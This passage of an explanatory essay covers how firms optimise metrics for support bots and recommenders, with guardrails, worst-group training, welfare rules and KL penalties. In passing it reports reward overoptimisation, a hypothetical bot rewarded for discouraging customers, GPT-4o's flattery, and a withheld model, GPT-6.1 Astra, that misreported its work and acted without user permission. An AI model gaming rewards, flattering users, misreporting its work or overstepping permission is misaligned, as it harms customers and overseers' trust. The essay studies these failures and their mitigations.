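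A weighted sum that charged $20 per repeat contact would also lead the firm to automate 40%. If conditions change, a fixed charge lets repeat contacts drift from the limit, so keeping to the limit requires changing the charge. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a recommender that updates the multiplier after each decision as it builds a list. When chat models are trained with such a limit, the standard method raises the multiplier while the model is breaching the limit and otherwise lowers it towards zero.

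YouTube has used limits of this kind on its live service. As Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, explain, a change as innocent as adding a feature to a model can push a secondary metric below its floor, and engineers then have to retune the weights by hand. Their system looks for the smallest weights that keep every secondary metric above its floor:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + …, subject to each metric ≥ its floor

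The system can test a set of weights without a live experiment. It uses pairs of randomly chosen videos that YouTube has shown to viewers in a small fraction of requests. It works out which video in each pair would rank higher under the new weights, then averages the metric over the higher-ranked videos. For one metric, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the results of 100 past A/B tests.

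In a live trial, Chang and colleagues deployed a model that they knew would reduce one property of the recommended videos. The property fell by 13.40% with a weight fixed by engineers, but by only 2.25% with automatic weights. The smaller fall is still nearly three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. The trial shows only that YouTube can hold a metric steady. The two guardrails concerned a property of the videos and the ranking of different formats, and they did not test whether viewers were better off.

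*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian method can guarantee only that a model meets its limit on average over training, and the firm has to release one particular model. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit:

reward − λ × max(expected cost − limit, 0)

Even this limit controls only an average across customers. A repeat-contact rate of 10% could mean 5% for nine-tenths of customers and 55% for the rest. A firm that worries about a particular group needs a separate limit for that group and enough data to tell when the system breaches it.

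### A guardrail from the same sample

Guardrail failures are harder to notice when the guardrail depends on the same customers as the target. Suppose that only 100 of a firm's 1,000 customers ever leave ratings or complain, and the firm trains an agent to raise the average rating, with a guardrail on complaints. Neither measure would show whether the agent was serving the other 900 customers badly.

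| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved for the 100 vocal customers | 85 | 90 |
| Problems solved for the 900 silent customers | 630 | 540 |
| Total solved | 715 | 630 |

The new agent passes because ratings go up and complaints go down, although it solves 85 fewer problems. It would also pass a second guardrail on thumbs-down ratings, or even a tenth guardrail, as long as each used the same 100 people, because nothing that happens to the other 900 can change the results.

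A guardrail protects silent customers only if it changes when their experience does. The share of problems solved in a random sample of chats meets this test, and checking about 500 chats for each agent would usually reveal a fall as large as this one. Repeat contacts meet it only partly, because they include silent customers who come back but miss those who give up. YouTube's random pairs remove the bias that comes from normally collecting data only on videos the ranking system has already chosen. There is still a bias in who responds, so a guardrail based on likes would reflect only the viewers who press the button.

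### Looking after the worst-served group

A weighted sum or a limit can still hide one group's bad service in an average. A firm can avoid this by training its system to minimise the largest group loss:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, L₃, …

where each L is the average loss for one group of customers. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on a program that judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so the program could do well on average by learning that men have dark hair. Ordinary training, stopped early, gave an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 25.0% for the worst group. Minimising the largest group loss raised the worst group's accuracy to 88.3% and reduced the average to 91.8%.

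Few firms would refuse that trade-off, but it depended on stopping the training early. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the program to the end, it memorised the photographs and made almost no errors on any group, so there was almost nothing left to improve for the worst group. On new photographs, accuracy for the worst group was then 41.1% under both objectives.

This method needs a group label for every training example. If a firm doesn't know the groups, it can use a more general form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss for the worst of a range of possible customer populations. One version covers any group that makes up at least a tenth of customers, so it minimises the average loss of the worst-served tenth. If 90 customers wait 5 minutes and 10 wait 45, the ordinary average is 9 minutes, but this objective equals 45. In Hashimoto's typing experiment, a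 training objective based on a similar principle kept more users of African-American English.

Sagawa and colleagues warn that a system that prepares for every possible population will be too pessimistic, because it will prepare for some that don't exist. The ten longest recorded waits might also result from a faulty clock. Using group labels is safer where the firm has them. With or without labels, the objective doesn't help customers whose losses the firm never recorded, including those who have already left.

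Small groups can also mislead a firm that looks only at the worst score. Suppose 20 groups of 50 customers all get the same service, which solves 60% of problems. By chance alone, the lowest group will score about 47% on average, and the firm will send help to people who were merely unlucky. It can reduce this error by merging small groups or discounting noisy scores before comparing them.

Researchers have applied worst-group training to recommenders. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) cites one system designed to help users who prefer less popular items, and a successor that aims to do this without harming performance on popular items. For chat models, a related method trains a separate reward model for each kind of preference and improves the chat model on whichever kind it satisfies least. *MPO* (2025) notes that this makes training unstable and expensive.

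A firm that can tell groups of users apart can sometimes serve them all without choosing between them. In an example from *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026), two-thirds of users belong to one group and one-third to another. Suppose a page has 10 slots, and the groups want the same items in 7 of them and different items in the other 3. A system that can't tell the groups apart fills those 3 slots with the majority's choices, so the average user gets 7 + 3 × 2/3 = 9 useful items, but the minority gets only 7. If the system can tell them apart, everyone gets 10. Recognising a customer's language or reason for contact may therefore do more good than any fairness formula, provided the firm can use that information lawfully and without prying.

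### Average, priority or worst group

When the groups do compete for the same staff, the firm has to decide whose gains matter most. The next table describes three policies for a firm with 600 customers in one group and 300 in another. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how well off the service leaves each customer.

| Policy | Large group | Small group | Average | Average of square roots | Worst group |
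|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast bot for everyone | 81 | 9 | **57.0** | 7.00 | 9 |
| Bot with an easy transfer to staff | 64 | 36 | 54.7 | **7.33** | 36 |
| Staff serve the small group first | 49 | 40 | 46.0 | 6.77 | **40** |

The best policy depends on the rule. The fast bot is best under the average, putting the small group first is best under the worst-group rule, and the easy transfer is best under the square-root rule. Taking square roots gives extra weight to the worse off, because raising a score from 9 to 16 adds as much as raising one from 64 to 81.

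A theorem supports using the average. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, the only way to combine people's welfare is to add it up. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates the conditions, individuals and society must both make consistent choices under risk, society must treat everyone alike, and society must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. But the theorem is about people's real welfare, so it doesn't support a firm's averaging of star ratings.

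Prioritarians reject the plain sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as giving extra weight to gains and losses that affect people at lower levels of well-being. The square-root column shows one version of this weighting.

The philosopher John Rawls is the best-known defender of putting the worst off first. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that such a rule leads to absurd decisions. In the last row of the table, for example, 600 people each lose 15 points compared with the easy transfer so that 300 people can each gain 4. That trade might be defensible if a score below 40 meant losing access to money or medicine, but it is hard to justify for a music app's help line.

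A firm that aims for equal scores can also reach equality by serving everybody badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this as the Levelling Down Objection in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to algorithms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests ruling out levelling down by adding a baseline for each group, set at what the group would have had without any fairness requirement. This works, but it can also block changes that would help the worse-off group. If the fast bot is the baseline, the large group is entitled to its 81 points, so the firm can't adopt the easy transfer even though it would quadruple the small group's score.

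LinkedIn, the professional network, has used a priority rule to review its A/B tests. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how the company applied the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of x)

Here x is a member's use of the site and ε is the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. The index A is 0 if everyone has the same x. Multiplying the average x by 1 − A gives the score that the decision-maker would consider just as good if every member had it. With ε = 0.5, this score is 49.0, 53.8 and 45.9 for the three policies in the table, which ranks them in the same order as the square roots.

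To find ε, LinkedIn's researchers ask people to imagine running a company that expects a million sessions a week, 95% of them from half its users, and to say how many sessions they would give up for a 70/30 split. Someone who would accept no fewer than 900,000 sessions has an ε of about 0.2, and someone who would accept as few as 750,000 has an ε of about 0.5. The exercise makes the value judgement explicit so that colleagues can debate it, though it doesn't prove that either answer is right.

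Over more than a year, the company analysed thousands of experiments this way, and each month a core team met the owners of the experiments that affected inequality most. One team had promoted a feature that increased inequality in engagement, and the company eventually cancelled it. The feature had seemed harmless because, on average, it did not harm the rest of the site. Saint-Jacques and colleagues also found that speeding up the site mostly helped its least active members.

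They point out that if a test leaves out the least active members and helps only the moderately active ones, inequality falls within the test but probably rises across the site. Because the index measured engagement, sending fewer notifications to the keenest members also counted as a reduction in inequality. Some of those members may have preferred fewer notifications, but the index can't distinguish that from making them worse off.

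Statistics can fill in the cells of such a table and show how uncertain they are, but whether 4 points for the small group are worth 15 for the large one is an ethical question. Denton and colleagues argue that designers should state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by whose values, and who bears the harm. A firm that keeps the plain average because it is the software's default has made all of these choices without discussing them.

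### Optimising less

If a firm can't improve its metric, it can optimise it less, most easily by stopping early. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a study in which Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Optimising for a smaller model's score kept raising that score, but the gold score rose only up to a point. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem without removing it.

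*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a way to use that turning point. Researchers first train a model without restraint to see where the gold score stops rising, then train again, aiming for the reward level at that point instead of the highest possible one. In the earlier containment example, problems solved peaked at a containment rate of 78%, so the firm would set 78% as the target and give no credit for anything above it. A better agent might do well at 85%, so the firm can raise the target if new reviews show that more problems are being solved at the higher rate.

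Another approach keeps the system close to a policy that people already trust:

maximise average reward − β × KL(new policy, trusted policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the trusted one's. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows that subtracting β times this distance from the reward is equivalent to limiting the distance, so choosing β sets another limit. The best new policy under this penalty multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each action by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

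Suppose a support bot gets a reward of 1 for answering a question, 0 for transferring the customer to a person and 2 for discouraging the customer, since discouraged customers rarely ask for a person.

| | Answers | Transfers | Discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| β = 0.25 | 52% | 1% | 47% |

With β = 1 the bot answers more questions and discourages few people, whereas with β = 0.25 it discourages almost half of them. The penalty doesn't help much if the faulty reward is large enough. If discouraging a customer earned 10 instead of 2, the bot would do it 99% of the time even with β = 1. Removing the action from the permitted list is safer, because its probability then stays at zero whatever the reward.

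A more basic objection is that the trusted policy may itself neglect people, and staying close to it would then preserve the neglect. A plausible but untested remedy is for the firm to change the policy in small steps, check each version on a random sample that includes silent customers, and make it the new trusted policy only if it passes.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines most of these designs in one objective for chat models:

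weighted sum of outcomes + λ × constrained outcomes − β × distance from the trusted model

A firm that uses it still has to choose the weights, the limits and β, so the combination doesn't remove any of the judgements.

A system can also hold back when it isn't confident that acting will help. In Uğurel and Yabe's simulation of an app that suggests outings, the ordinary recommender left 39.7% of users worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. Suggesting a place only when the expected benefit passed a threshold cut this to about 31% and more than doubled the average benefit. The best versions withheld 45% to 62% of suggestions, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender. Raising the threshold further eventually made results worse because the app hardly suggested anything. The users were simulated, so a company would need to run its own trial before accepting so many lost clicks.

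Finally, a firm can rotate its metrics or withhold some of them. It might compare versions of the system on repeat contacts one quarter and on reviewed chats the next, while a separate team keeps a third measure hidden from the developers. A system that has learned to exploit one metric then gets no lasting reward for it. But each launch decision that uses the hidden measure reveals a little about it, and after enough rounds the developers will be selecting for it, so the team should consult it rarely. This suggestion, too, is based on reasoning rather than trials.

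### Who gets paid and who can say no

Some of the pressure to improve a metric comes from people rather than software. To keep complaints useful as a warning, a firm can have staff investigate any serious complaint they can verify, however few people make it, and avoid tying anyone's pay to reducing the total. Users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery served as such a warning. The firm can still watch the total for sudden changes, and managers who want a measure of progress can review a random sample of chats. There is little direct evidence on how well firms keep to such a rule when complaint numbers look bad.

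A client can tie payment more closely to solved problems by paying later. In the example of 100 contacts, a vendor that counted silence as a resolution billed $74.25 for 45 solved problems. Paying $1.65 per solved problem would cost the client the same, but the vendor would no longer earn anything from customers who give up, so it would have a reason to help them.

The bill still has to be based on an independent check of a random sample, because waiting a week before paying misses customers who give up. With a sample of 200 conversations, the margin of error could raise or lower the bill by about 11%. Vendors can also fairly object that a bot may give the right answer and the client's warehouse may then lose the parcel. The contract could exclude such cases, though the two sides will argue about some of them. The terms are untested here, so a small pilot would be a sensible start.

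Someone also needs the authority to stop a launch even when its metrics are good. OpenAI promised to act on warnings like those its testers gave about GPT-4o, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. The trial should catch some faults, though people who volunteer to test software aren't typical customers.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy. OpenAI held Astra back even though it had improved on laziness.

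OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

This is good evidence that a company can turn down a more capable product, but weaker evidence that anyone would block a launch on judgement alone. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed alignment tests, whereas the testers of the flattering GPT-4o had only a feeling that something was off. A veto based on judgement alone will sometimes stop a good product. The firm can limit the damage by asking for written reasons and a quick follow-up test, and the person who holds the veto shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch.
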